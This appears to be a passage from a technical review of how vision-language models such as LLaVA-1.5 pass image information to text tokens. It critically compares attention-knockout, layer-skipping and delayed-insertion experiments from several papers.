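When generated tokens could not attend to image tokens in any layer, the average F1 was 0.4, about half the practical maximum. For one photograph, the normal description mentioned a pigeon, a bagel and a plastic spoon. The blocked run kept only the pigeon, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of one third and an F1 of 0.5. It also described the pigeon's droppings falling through the air, which the normal description did not mention. GPT-4 did not count the droppings as an invented object, so the score does not reflect all of the damage.

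This cut has the same effect as deleting the cached vision tokens before generation. The result fits Fan and colleagues' finding on MM-Vet that the question tokens hold the gist of an image but not its details.

Kaduri and colleagues also tested what the gist includes. They processed each image with the request "describe the image", kept only the stored states of that request, and then asked yes-or-no questions from MME, where guessing would give 50 percent. The model got 73.5 percent right on scenes, 72.5 percent on artworks and 70 percent on celebrities, but only 46.7 percent on counting and the same on colour. Adding the 5 percent of vision tokens that received the most attention raised the average over ten tasks from 61.0 to 81.5 percent, close to the full model's 84.8 percent.

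Cutting image → question in all layers gave an F1 of 0. The replies were repeated apologies or statements that the model had no access to visual content. Kaduri and colleagues take this as evidence that the question tokens hold an essential compressed version of the image. Another possible explanation is that the blocked tokens include the last prompt token, which determines the first word of the reply. If no image information reaches that token, the model may start an apology, and the next words may continue it even though they can attend to the image. In that case, the question tokens may be needed more for detecting that there is an image to describe than for carrying its content. Starting the reply with "The image shows" while keeping the block in place would help distinguish between these explanations.

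To compare layers, Kaduri and colleagues started each cut at a chosen layer and continued it through the last layer. Cuts that started after layer 40 made hardly any difference, and most of the change came between layers 20 and 40. They then left the image accessible only in layers 20 to 40. F1 was between 0.75 and 0.81 whichever attention edges they cut, even when they cut the image off from both question and generated tokens. The descriptions still named nearly the same objects, although text tokens had no access to the image in about three quarters of the layers.

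In this model, the generated tokens attended most to the image in layers 0 to 5, but the descriptions did not depend on attention in those layers. The pattern was similar in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where layers 4 to 20 were the important ones. This seems to conflict with the results of Ghosh and colleagues, in which captions depended on vision tokens until the later layers. The difference may be partly because a list of objects is a more forgiving measure than the wording of a caption.

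### A staged flow through the question

Zhang and colleagues studied short answers using 5,525 GQA questions of six types, mainly on the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B. Three types offer a choice, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" The other three ask where an object is, what two objects have in common, or whether particular objects are present. For each layer, numbered from 0, they blocked attention in a window of nine layers centred on it and measured the relative change in the probability of the answer.

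Stopping question tokens from attending to image tokens lowered the probability in two ranges of layers. Blocking this attention in windows centred on layers 0 to 4 lowered it by about 60 percent on average. Blocking it in windows around layer 10 lowered it by about 21 percent for four of the question types and by less for the other two. Since a window centred on layer 4 covers layers 0 to 8, the first drop could partly come from layers above 4.

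Blocking attention from the last position to the question tokens in the middle layers lowered the probability of the answer, by up to about 30 percent for questions that offer a choice between two attributes. Blocking attention from the last position to the image tokens made almost no difference, apart from a slight effect on questions about where an object is. Zhang and colleagues infer that image information enters the question tokens in two stages and then moves from the question to the last position.

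To see what each stage transfers, they divided the vision tokens into those that covered the objects in the question and all others. Blocking the question's attention to the other tokens caused most of the first drop, and blocking its attention to the object tokens caused most of the second. They conclude that the question first receives general information about the image and later the relevant details. But there are usually many more of the other tokens, so the first drop may partly reflect how much of the image they blocked. Blocking equal numbers of random vision tokens would help test this. The two-stage pattern was not caused by the few tokens with unusually large vectors that may summarise the whole image, because it remained when they left these out, about three per image.

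The first stage is less certain in other models. The early drop is much smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and a version of LLaVA built on Llama 3 shows only one drop. Zhang and colleagues still see two stages in the Llama 3 version, because the other tokens matter more in the lower layers and the object tokens matter more just above them. The smaller drop in the 7B model fits Kaduri and colleagues' finding that most of the transfer in that model happens in layers 4 to 20.

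The evidence for the final step, from question to last position, is indirect. Cutting this connection also blocks information from the question's own words, so the 30 percent drop alone does not show that image information travels along this path. Zhang and colleagues ran a related test on Vicuna-13B, the text-only model from which LLaVA-1.5-13B was built, with detailed written captions in place of images. Making the same cut in the middle layers lowered the probability in this test too.

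The caption test makes the near-zero result for images more convincing, because knockout did detect a direct path from the captions to the last position in Vicuna's lower layers. That result still does not rule out direct reading of the image spread over many layers, since even the widest window, 15 layers, left 25 layers unblocked.

When a question lists the possible answers, much of the information seems to collect at those options. For choices between attributes or categories, blocking the last position from attending to the correct option lowered the probability of the answer, and blocking it from attending to the wrong option raised it. Blocking the rest of the question had little effect. For relation questions such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", where the options come in the middle, blocking the correct option had less effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest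 that options at the end can gather information from the whole question, because the causal mask lets them attend to everything before them.

More recent models give similar results. *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B short videos and asked them to choose between a correct Italian description and one with a small error, using 4,800 such pairs. The experiment stopped one part of the prompt at a time from attending to the video, and found that the models took in visual information mainly at the two candidate descriptions. Attention was blocked in all layers at once, so the results cannot show in which layer the blocking matters. The paper's curves over layers come from applying the logit lens to the blocked run, and show how the preference for the correct description develops through the model.

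*From Senses to Decisions* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which also processes sound. Blocking the question's attention to both video and audio caused large drops in the middle layers, while blocking the last position's attention to them changed almost nothing.

### Naming an object

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion with LLaVA-1.5-7B. They wrote questions for 100 images, such as "What is on the truck?", and started the model's reply with "It is a", so that the next word had to name the object. They then blocked attention from the last position to the vision tokens that covered the object, either in one of five fixed windows of ten or eleven layers or in all layers. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

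| Vision tokens blocked from the last position | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| The object and adjacent tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| The object and tokens up to two away | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Everything except the object and adjacent tokens | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

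Blocking the object did the most harm in layers 15 to 24. Neo and colleagues conclude that the last position takes information about the object directly from its vision tokens in the middle to late layers. The exact layers are uncertain, because the gap between 0.88 and 0.93 in the first row is about five answers out of 100 and neighbouring windows share several layers. In a second model, LLaVA-Phi-3, blocking attention in a sliding window of ten layers also had the largest effect in the middle to late layers, so the general region is probably right.

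In the last column, the last position could not attend to the object or its surroundings in any layer, but the model still kept 67 percent of its accuracy. It kept only 13 percent when Neo and colleagues instead replaced the same vision tokens at the input with an average vision token. This suggests that much of the information about the object reaches the answer by paths other than direct reading. It could travel through the question, the words "It is", or vision tokens elsewhere in the image that attended to the object. The experiment does not distinguish between these paths, because Neo and colleagues never blocked attention from the last position to the whole image, or from the question to the image.

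They did test one path within the image. Earlier work had suggested that the model might summarise a picture in its bottom row of vision tokens, which come last and can attend to all the others. Stopping that row from attending to the rest of the image changed no answers in any window of layers. This is evidence against the model using such a summary to name objects, but it is a much narrower test than blocking all attention among vision tokens.

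### Where the two accounts conflict

Zhang and colleagues found that blocking the last position from attending to the entire image had almost no effect. Neo and colleagues found that blocking it from attending to a small part of the image, within a single window, removed up to a fifth of the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues hold that the question can carry image information, and nothing in Neo and colleagues' results contradicts this. The two groups disagree on whether the last position also needs the image directly in the middle to late layers.

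Model size does not explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues saw the same near-zero effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Window width explains little of it, because nine and ten layers are almost the same and even 15-layer windows showed no important direct path for questions about attributes. Neo and colleagues did the most damage by blocking attention across all layers, which Zhang and colleagues did not test, but the single-window results already conflict.

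Zhang and colleagues measured probability, which is more sensitive than accuracy, so their choice of score should have had the opposite effect. The starting probabilities could still matter. A model choosing between "wood" and "metal" may strongly favor one, while a model naming an object chooses among thousands of nouns, so a small disturbance may change its answer.

The differences between the tasks could well change the path. The question "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" contains the object and both possible answers, so the tokens for "door", "wood" and "metal" can each collect matching information from the image before the last position needs it. "What is on the truck?" doesn't contain the answer, a dog. Its tokens can attend to the truck and its surroundings, but the name of the object first has to appear at the end of the prompt. This explanation fits Zhang and colleagues'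 own data, in which the only question type with a slight direct effect asks where an object is and lists no options.

Another difference is the opening "It is a". A noun must come next, and the model may have learned to look for an object at such positions. Neo and colleagues also left the background visible when they blocked the object. The last position could then attend to a truck with nothing on it, which might mislead the model more than having no direct access to the image. In the size-estimation experiments of Meivar and colleagues, misleading visual evidence also did more harm than having no visual evidence.

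Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) later used a different method in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They found that the task and a list of options can both change the path that visual information takes, and that a model may also reroute information around a cut.

A direct comparison would use the same questions with and without options, such as "What is on the truck?" and "What is on the truck, a dog or a cat?", and test each version with and without "It is a". If the options cause image information to move into the question, blocking the whole image from the last position in all layers should hurt performance less when the question includes options. Neither 2024 study can settle this, because each used a single prompt format and varied only which edges were blocked and in which layers.

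### What a drop in accuracy assumes

All these conclusions assume that removing an edge removes only the information that flowed along it. This is already slightly wrong, because renormalising the remaining attention weights changes how much the token takes from other tokens, and that change affects every later token that attends to it. The model may also process the text less well at a question token that can't attend to the image, and the resulting drop in score would look like an effect of missing image information. Blocked runs can depart far from normal behaviour, as the apologies of InternVL2-76B show.

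The number of attention edges cut does not reliably predict the damage. LLaVA-1.5 has 24 vision tokens in the bottom row of the image and 552 above it, so isolating that row removes 13,248 edges in each head of each layer. In Neo and colleagues' experiment, this changed none of the answers. Blocking the last position from attending to the object and its neighbours removes only a few dozen edges, but the model lost a third of its answers when this was done in all layers. A model can therefore lose many edges without being disrupted, although this comparison provides little evidence about cuts that affect text tokens.

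For those cuts, a better check would keep the photograph in the prompt but ask something unrelated to it, such as the capital of France. If blocking image → question lowers the probability of "Paris", the cut does damage unrelated to missing visual information. The 60 percent drop in the early layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B particularly needs this check, because the cut there stops every question token from attending to any of the 576 vision tokens before the model has done most of its processing of the question.

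## Skipping layers for vision tokens

Skipping a layer for the vision tokens keeps that layer from changing them. Attention knockout stops the text tokens from attending to the vision tokens in chosen layers, but those layers still update the vision tokens. Skipping can therefore test whether the language model has to process the image further, after the encoder and the connector, before the text can use it.

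### Four operations under one name

Researchers use "skipping" for at least four operations. To compare them, let $V^{\ell}$ be the hidden states of all vision tokens after layer $\ell$, and $T^{\ell}$ those of all text tokens. A normal layer computes

$$V^{\ell} = V^{\ell-1} + g_\ell(V^{\ell-1}), \qquad T^{\ell} = T^{\ell-1} + u_\ell(T^{\ell-1}, V^{\ell-1})$$

where $g_\ell$ and $u_\ell$ stand for everything that attention and the MLP add. (The few text tokens before the image also affect $g_\ell$, which the notation leaves out.) If text tokens have no vision tokens to attend to, their update is $u_\ell(T^{\ell-1}, \varnothing)$.

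| Operation | Vision tokens in a skipped layer | Text update in a skipped layer | What text tokens see there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed insertion at layer k | absent; $V^0$ enters at layer k | $u_\ell(T^{\ell-1}, \varnothing)$ | only text |
| Freezing, unreadable | $V^{\ell} = V^{\ell-1}$ | $u_\ell(T^{\ell-1}, \varnothing)$ | only text |
| Freezing, readable | $V^{\ell} = V^{\ell-1}$ | $u_\ell(T^{\ell-1}, V^{\ell-1})$ | text and the old vision states |
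| Trained bypass | absent; a newly learned $\tilde{V}^0$ enters at layer k | $\tilde{u}_\ell(T^{\ell-1}, \varnothing)$, with newly learned weights | only text |

Delayed insertion gives the same answer as freezing vision tokens from the first layer onward and preventing text tokens from reading them, as long as the text keeps its position numbers. A vision token has no effect on the text while no layer updates it and no text token reads it. Freezing is more flexible because the range of frozen layers can start at any layer.

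When vision tokens are frozen but text tokens can still attend to them, each layer applies its own key and value matrices to the unchanged states. A question token can therefore get different information from the same vision token in layer 20 than in layer 25.

A trained bypass works like delayed insertion, except that the model is trained with the bypass in place. The connector and the later layers can adapt to the bypass, so a good score shows what the new model can do without the skipped layers but doesn't show what those layers did in the original model.

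### Comparing skipping with knockout

Palacios and colleagues froze the vision tokens and made them unreadable. They compared this with knockout alone in LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B), LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (4B and 8B), InternVL2-8B and Cambrian-8B, using 2,000 questions from each of six benchmarks. They ran one cumulative sweep from the first layer upward and another with a five-layer sliding window.

Skipping the first six layers left the average normalised score above 0.90 in every model. This still allows for a modest effect. On GQA, where the image adds 22.8 points to LLaVA-1.5-7B's score, a normalised score of 0.90 would mean a loss of about 2.3 points. The average normalised score fell to about the level of a model without the image only when the skipped range covered around half of the network.

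Skipping a five-layer window for vision tokens did the most harm around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 16 in OneVision-4B and layer 12 in InternVL2-8B. Skipping windows at the beginning or end of the model had no clear effect. The sensitive region is therefore a quarter of the way through LLaVA's 32 layers but more than two fifths of the way through OneVision's 36.

Skipping and knockout both stop the text tokens from drawing on the vision tokens, but only skipping also stops the vision tokens from being updated. Any difference in performance between the two therefore comes from the missing updates. In OneVision-4B, knockout at layers 6 to 12 did little harm, but the model lost much of its performance when the vision tokens skipped these layers. Palacios and colleagues conclude that these layers process the image on its own before later layers pass the information to the text.

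The result shows that later layers of OneVision depend on those updates, but it is less clear what the updates contribute. Skipping them would do harm whether they add an analysis of the image, such as which patches belong to the same object, or only convert the vision states into a form that the later layers can use.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B the two curves fall together, and Palacios and colleagues infer that the model processes the image and transfers it to the text in the same layers. But the curves would also coincide if LLaVA's layers did no useful processing of the image. They show only that when the text tokens can't attend to the vision tokens in a layer, removing the vision tokens' updates as well lowers performance only slightly more. An experiment that froze the vision tokens but still let the text tokens attend to them would test whether the updates matter when the image is available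 to the text.

The seventh model, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, receives the image through separate cross-attention layers, so its language model never updates any vision tokens. Palacios and colleagues switched off some of these layers. With only those between layers 10 and 65 active, the model reached 103.5 percent of its full performance, and with only the others active it reached 39.5 percent. This experiment resembles knockout more than skipping. It supports the claim that information moves from the image to the text mainly in the middle of the model, but it can't show which layers need to process the image.

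### Freezing tokens that the text can still read

To save computation, *ShortV* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) freezes vision tokens. In a frozen layer, these tokens form no queries and skip the MLP, but the layer still computes their keys and values so that text tokens can attend to them.

To choose the layers, they froze the vision tokens in one layer at a time and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. The contribution score of layer $\ell$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

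$$LC_\ell = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{p_\ell(w)}$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability that the intact model gives to word $w$, and $p_\ell(w)$ is its probability with the vision tokens frozen in layer $\ell$. The last layer always scores zero, because nothing reads the vision tokens after it. In LLaVA-1.5, on 2,000 examples from GQA and the captioning set Flickr30K, the first layers and the deep layers scored lowest.

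Yuan and colleagues then froze the layers with the lowest scores, which they had computed from just 40 examples. In their default setting for LLaVA-1.5-7B, they froze 19 layers. Counting from 0, these are layers 0, 2, 3, 12 and 17 to 31. The vision tokens still changed in the other 13 layers. The table shows what happened as they froze more layers. Its last column normalises the GQA results so that zero is the 39.1 percent that Palacios and colleagues measured without the image.

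| Frozen layers (of 32) | Average over seven benchmarks, % of intact model | Flickr30K captions (CIDEr) | GQA accuracy | GQA normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 74.9 | 61.9 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 99.8 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 99.0 | 72.8 | 61.0 | 0.96 |
| 19 | 99.0 | 71.3 | 60.9 | 0.96 |
| 24 | 92.2 | 64.2 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| 28 | 81.2 | 53.6 | 52.0 | 0.57 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the result for 19 layers as nearly no loss of performance. That is fair for short answers, but captioning performance drops by about 5 percent. With 28 frozen layers, the average of 81 percent understates the damage on GQA, where the model loses over two fifths of what it gained from the image. The updates in LLaVA's middle layers therefore matter when text tokens can attend to the vision tokens. A lack of useful image processing in these layers probably does not explain why the skipping and knockout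 curves coincide.

In the upper half of the model, updating the vision tokens matters much less than keeping them available to the text tokens. Yuan and colleagues also tested the method of Lin and colleagues, which removes all vision tokens after layer 16. GQA accuracy fell to 55.1 percent, compared with 60.9 percent when the vision tokens were frozen in 19 layers. On VQAv2, another set of short questions, accuracy fell from 76.5 to 66.3 percent with removal and to 75.7 percent with freezing. Both methods stop the updates in nearly the same upper layers, but only freezing lets the text tokens keep attending to the vision tokens. LLaVA's upper layers therefore still use the image, but they can use vision states from about halfway up the model with little loss of accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for captions by substituting vision states from earlier layers.

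Both groups also skipped layers for text. Palacios and colleagues found that on text-only benchmarks, skipping a few early layers brought performance close to chance, and only the second half of the model tolerated losing a small window of layers. They suggest that early layers assemble pieces of words into words and phrases, a step that vision tokens mostly don't need. When Yuan and colleagues froze the text tokens in the 19 layers with the lowest scores for text, GQA accuracy fell to 2.9 percent.

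This contrast exaggerates how differently the model treats the two kinds of token. The answer comes from the last text position, so freezing the text tokens also freezes the state that becomes the answer and stops the question tokens from taking in information from the image. Freezing vision tokens has neither effect. A fairer comparison would replace the image with a written caption and freeze only the caption's tokens, while the question tokens and the last position update normally.

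### Predicting which layers can be skipped

The contribution score requires a separate run of the model for every layer. Running the model once and measuring how much each layer changes the vision tokens takes less compute. The usual measure is cosine distance, which is 0 if a token's state keeps its direction and 1 if it turns by 90 degrees. Yuan and colleagues compared three ways of choosing 19 layers to freeze in LLaVA-1.5-7B. GQA accuracy was 60.9 percent with the contribution score, 59.5 with cosine distance and 56.1 with a random choice. They say cosine distance makes early layers look more dispensable than they are, because a small early change can affect every later layer.

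Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Skip-It?*, try to give such measures a theoretical basis by defining four kinds of redundancy. A layer is geometrically redundant if the average cosine distance between its input and output states is small, and proximally redundant if nearly all states move less than some threshold. It is functionally redundant if the best possible prediction of the answer is almost the same from the output as from the input, and informationally redundant if the input almost determines the output. They acknowledge that the last definition has little use for layers, since a layer's input always determines its output.

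Their first theorem links a small movement to a small effect on prediction. Let $X_{\ell-1}$ and $X_\ell$ be the states before and after the layer, scaled to length 1, and let $Z$ be the correct answer in numerical form. If the average cosine distance is below $\epsilon/2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,\mathbb{E}[Z \mid X_\ell] - \mathbb{E}[Z \mid X_{\ell-1}]\,\big\|^2 < 2(\alpha^2 + \beta^2)\,\epsilon$$

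The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ limit how quickly the best prediction can change when either state changes. If they are large, even a tiny change in a state could change the best prediction a lot.

A wider gap between the theorem and skipping in practice is that the theorem assumes an ideal predictor. $\mathbb{E}[Z \mid X_{\ell-1}]$ is what that predictor would output given the states from layer $\ell-1$, but the remaining layers of a VLM have fixed weights, which training fitted to the updated states. Those layers may not be able to use the old states, even if all the information is still there.

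Small changes can also add up across layers, which comparing only neighbouring layers would miss. A cosine distance of 0.025 corresponds to a turn of about 13 degrees. Four such turns in the same direction make about 51 degrees, or a cosine distance of 0.38.

For delayed insertion, Hartman and colleagues require that the skipped layers change the vision tokens little and that the text tokens take in little image information there. They judge the second condition by the answer token's attention to the vision tokens, which is low in early layers. But this measure leaves out the question tokens, and knockout results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that these take in image information early in LLaVA-1.5-13B.

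They then tested delayed insertion on models without retraining them. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the cosine distance measures how much vision tokens change on average at layer 4.

| Model and type of question | Cosine distance | No delay | Insertion at layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, general | 0.025 | 56.4 | 55.3 | 37.0 | 26.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, general | 0.025 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 74.7 | 50.1 |
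| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, general | 0.006 | 77.0 | 72.1 | 63.0 | 51.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, text and documents | 0.007 | 70.3 | 54.0 | 44.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, general | 0.032 | 82.3 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 52.6 |

Accuracies are best compared within a row. The two LLaVA-1.5 models start 22 points apart here, but Palacios and colleagues found them almost equal on GQA, so the questions or the scoring probably differed.

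Hartman and colleagues conclude that their conditions predict when skipping is viable. The conditions fit LLaVA-1.5, which tolerates inserting vision tokens at layer 4 and does much worse at layer 12, but they don't explain the differences between models. LLaVA-NeXT changes its vision tokens about a quarter as much as LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 4, yet it loses more from the same delay, including 16 points on questions about text and documents. Qwen2.5-VL has nearly the same cosine distance as LLaVA-1.5 and loses 24 points. A small distance therefore does not guarantee that a model can do without the layer, though it may still help to rank layers within one model.

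The effect also depends on the task. When vision tokens were inserted at layer 8, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered far fewer questions correctly, but its caption score rose from 0.82 to 0.90 on CIDEr, which measures how closely wording matches human captions. Hartman and colleagues suggest that a request for a caption needs less early processing than a specific question, because the model has less to work out about which visual information is relevant.

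### Training a model to bypass early layers

Choraria, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepInsert*, trained LLaVA-1.5 with the vision tokens entering at a middle layer, and retrained the ordinary version for comparison. When the tokens entered at layer 4, the 7B and 13B models matched or beat the ordinary version on average. At layer 8, they lost about 1 percent. An audio model trained the same way stayed fairly competitive even when the sound tokens entered at layer 24.

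They mention that masking the vision tokens in early layers should in theory have the same effect as skipping those layers, but worked noticeably worse. In both cases the text tokens attend only to text in those layers, so the difference must come from something else, possibly that the early layers still updated the masked tokens. Palacios and colleagues found the opposite in OneVision-4B, which they did not retrain. Masking did little harm in layers 6 to 12, while skipping did a lot.

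In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with five different entry layers for the vision tokens. This later study has the same first author as *VisiPruner*. Each score is an average over several benchmarks.

| Entry layer | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Avoiding hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 |
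| 4 | 58.7 | 36.6 | 56.4 | 61.2 |
| 5 | 58.4 | 36.7 | 56.8 | 61.1 |
| 6 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 56.0 | 61.1 |
| 8 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 52.7 | 61.1 |
| 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 |

Fan and colleagues found that the models locate objects better when vision tokens enter at layers 4 to 6. They conclude that processing the image in shallower layers is unnecessary and may even disturb its spatial structure. But the improvement may have another cause. In the same study, they deleted the roughly 30 percent of vision tokens that were almost identical in every photograph, and the original model's score for locating objects rose from 54.0 to 57.7 without retraining or skipping any layers.

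They also trained versions of the model in which either attention or the MLP added nothing to the vision tokens, while text tokens could still attend to them. General scores hardly changed, but the score for locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2 in one version and to 50.6 in the other. In the summary of results, the larger fall comes from removing attention among vision tokens, but in the detailed results it comes from removing the MLP. Two rows have evidently been swapped somewhere. The experiment still shows that locating objects depends on further processing of the vision tokens, but we can't tell which part of the layer does that processing.

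Palacios and colleagues kept all layers in place for the vision tokens and repeated the second stage of LLaVA-1.5-7B's training, updating only some of the layers. Training layers 6 to 16, counting from 0, gave 98.9 percent of full training's performance across 20 benchmarks, while training the other 21 layers gave 93.7 percent. In OneVision-4B, training layers 8 to 25 gave 100.4 percent and training the remaining layers gave 98.0 percent.

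This adds evidence about learning that skipping layers cannot provide. To learn visual tasks, LLaVA needs changes to its middle layers more than to its outer ones. The outer layers needed little or no adjustment, but they may still be useful for images because they still ran with the weights they had from text.

LLaVA's gap of 5.2 points may also partly reflect damage to its language ability. On six text-only benchmarks, it reached 99.4 percent of the fully trained model's performance with the middle layers trained, but only 91.7 percent with the outer layers trained. Training the outer layers lowered its score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 60.5 to 41.9 percent. OneVision lost nothing on text in either condition, so its gap of 2.4 points is a better estimate of the effect on vision. Palacios and colleagues also found that the advantage of the middle layers tended to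 be larger on benchmarks where models depend more on the image. The rank correlation was about 0.5, and damage to language alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

### Why a skippable layer may still do something

The strongest evidence that a skippable layer can still do something comes from comparing models with and without retraining. When Hartman and colleagues inserted the vision tokens of the original LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 8, its accuracy on general questions fell from 56.4 to 37.0 percent. When Fan and colleagues trained the same architecture with the vision tokens entering at layer 8, its score on general questions fell only from 58.7 to 57.9. The benchmarks differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap between these drops. The original model relies on its early layers to process the image, but a retrained model can do without that processing.

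Even without retraining, a model can absorb a missing update. Because of the residual connection, the vision states after the last layer $L$ are a sum:

$$V^{L} = V^{0} + g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_L$$

Skipping layer $j$ removes $g_j$ and leaves $V^0$ and the earlier updates unchanged. The later updates change because their inputs have changed. The skip can be harmless because $g_j$ was small compared with the rest of the sum, or because later layers add something similar to $g_j$.

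The first explanation is plausible for early layers. Fan and colleagues found that vision tokens enter LLaVA with much longer vectors than text tokens. The attention and MLP blocks rescale their input to a standard size, so the size of an update depends little on the length of the state. Suppose an update has length 10 and is at a right angle to the state. If the state has length 100, the cosine distance is 0.005. If the state has length 20, the distance is 0.11, about twenty times larger for the same update. A small cosine distance in early layers may therefore be due more to long vision vectors than to layers that do little.

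To test this, Fan and colleagues shrank the vision vectors to a hundredth of their length. The early layers then changed the vectors much as they change text tokens, but the model's image understanding got worse. The researchers infer that the connector makes the vectors long so that they pass through the shallow layers almost untouched. The result fits this explanation, but the model was never trained on vision vectors this short, which alone could have caused the decline.

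Fan and colleagues also found direct evidence that later layers can take over the early layers' processing of vision tokens. For each vision token on a labelled object, they checked whether the object's name was among the words whose embeddings were closest to the token's hidden state. In the original model, it was for about 2 percent of these tokens at the input and about 10 percent after the seventh layer, so the early layers do change the vision tokens in a recognisable way. In the models trained with late entry, the share was about as low at the point of entry as at the original model's input, and then rose over a wider range of later layers.

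This measurement covers models that had learned to work with a bypass. Palacios and colleagues skipped the first six layers of models that had not learned to do so and still got scores above 0.90. It is not yet known why. Either the answers do not depend on the object names that emerge in those layers, or the later layers produce the names anyway. Repeating the word lookup on LLaVA-1.5-7B with those layers skipped would help decide between the two explanations. If the share of recognisable tokens still reached 10 percent by the middle of the model, the later layers would have made up for the missing updates.

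## Why masking and skipping the same early layers disagree

LLaVA-1.5 does nearly as well as usual when its vision tokens skip the first few layers, but masking the image in the same layers can reduce its performance far more. In *Unmasking the functionality of early layers in VLMs*, Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) measured both effects on the same questions. They concluded that the early layers mostly pass the vision tokens on unchanged, and that masking is a misleading test of what those layers do. The difference between the two effects is large, but its cause is less certain than they suggest.

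### One set of questions, two interventions

The experiment used the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 on Visual7W, a set of questions about everyday photographs. Each prompt held the vision tokens, then the question with its options, and the model had to answer A, B, C or D. In slightly tidied notation, the three runs of a model with $\ell$ layers are

$$Y_{\text{base}} = \mathrm{VLM}_{\ell}(X_{\text{text}}, X_{\text{vis}})$$

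$$Y_{\text{mask}} = \mathrm{VLM}_{\ell}\big(M_k(X_{\text{text}}, X_{\text{vis}})\big)$$

$$Y_{\text{skip}} = \mathrm{VLM}_{\ell-k}\big(\mathrm{VLM}_{k}(X_{\text{text}}),\, X_{\text{vis}}\big)$$

In the masked run, $M_k$ blocks attention to and from the vision tokens in the first $k$ layers, but the tokens still pass through those layers. The skipped run uses delayed insertion, which adds the vision tokens only after those layers, without retraining the model. The table gives accuracy in percent, with layers counted from 0.

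| Layers affected | 7B, masked | 7B, skipped | 13B, masked | 13B, skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 57.9 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| 0–3 | 37.0 | 54.9 | 37.8 | 78.8 |
| 0–7 | 31.6 | 35.7 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| 0–11 | 26.9 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 43.3 |
| 0–15 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 26.8 | 40.0 |

Guessing among four options gives 25 percent accuracy. Masking the first four layers leaves the 7B model with about 36 percent of its advantage over guessing, while skipping them leaves it with 91 percent. The 13B model keeps 24 percent of its advantage with masking and loses nothing with skipping. Each model's accuracy without the image would be a better baseline than guessing, but Hartman and colleagues do not report it.

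In the 7B model, the disagreement is almost confined to those four layers. When both interventions extend to eight layers, the two scores are within 4.1 points of each other. At twelve layers, both scores are too close to guessing to show a difference. The claim that early layers can be skipped but not masked therefore holds for only the first eighth of the 7B model's layers. It holds for more layers in the 13B model, whose score drops 8 points when vision tokens skip eight of its 40 layers.

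The paper doesn't report error bars or the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, the difference between two independent scores in this range would have a standard error of about 2 points. The 18-point gap at layers 0 to 3 would then be much too large to attribute to chance, the 4-point gap at layers 0 to 7 would be borderline, and the 1-point gain from skipping in the 13B model could easily be chance.

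Scores fell similarly in other tests of delayed insertion without retraining. Choraria and colleagues inserted the vision tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, which lowered its POPE score from the normal 86.0 to 84.4, 77.9, 56.3 and 47.8, respectively. LTU, a model that answers questions about sounds, normally has 81.3 percent accuracy on a sound-classification test. Its accuracy was 81.7 percent with insertion at layer 4 and 74.5 percent with insertion at layer 8. Neither test included masking.

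### The copying hypothesis

To explain why skipping does so little harm, Hartman and colleagues propose that early layers act as "copying heads" for vision tokens. They define a layer as a copying head if

$$d(x_{\ell-1}, x_\ell) < \epsilon$$

where $x_{\ell-1}$ and $x_\ell$ are a token's states before and after the layer, $d$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is a small number. The name comes from research on text-only models, where certain attention heads copy information from one token to another. Here it means something simpler. A token keeps its own state from one layer to the next, and since the residual connection already carries that state upward, a layer can "copy" it just by adding very little.

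Their most direct evidence is that, in both models, the early layers change the vision tokens much less than the text tokens, as measured by cosine distance. Using the logit lens, they also found that the top word for a vision token after the first layer was still the top word in layers 2 to 4 more than 80 percent of the time, while the top words for text tokens kept changing.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The small cosine distances may be partly due to the large norms of LLaVA's vision vectors. The top word is a coarse measure, because a state can change a lot while its top word stays the same. Both results are consistent with copying, but also with layers that make small, useful changes.

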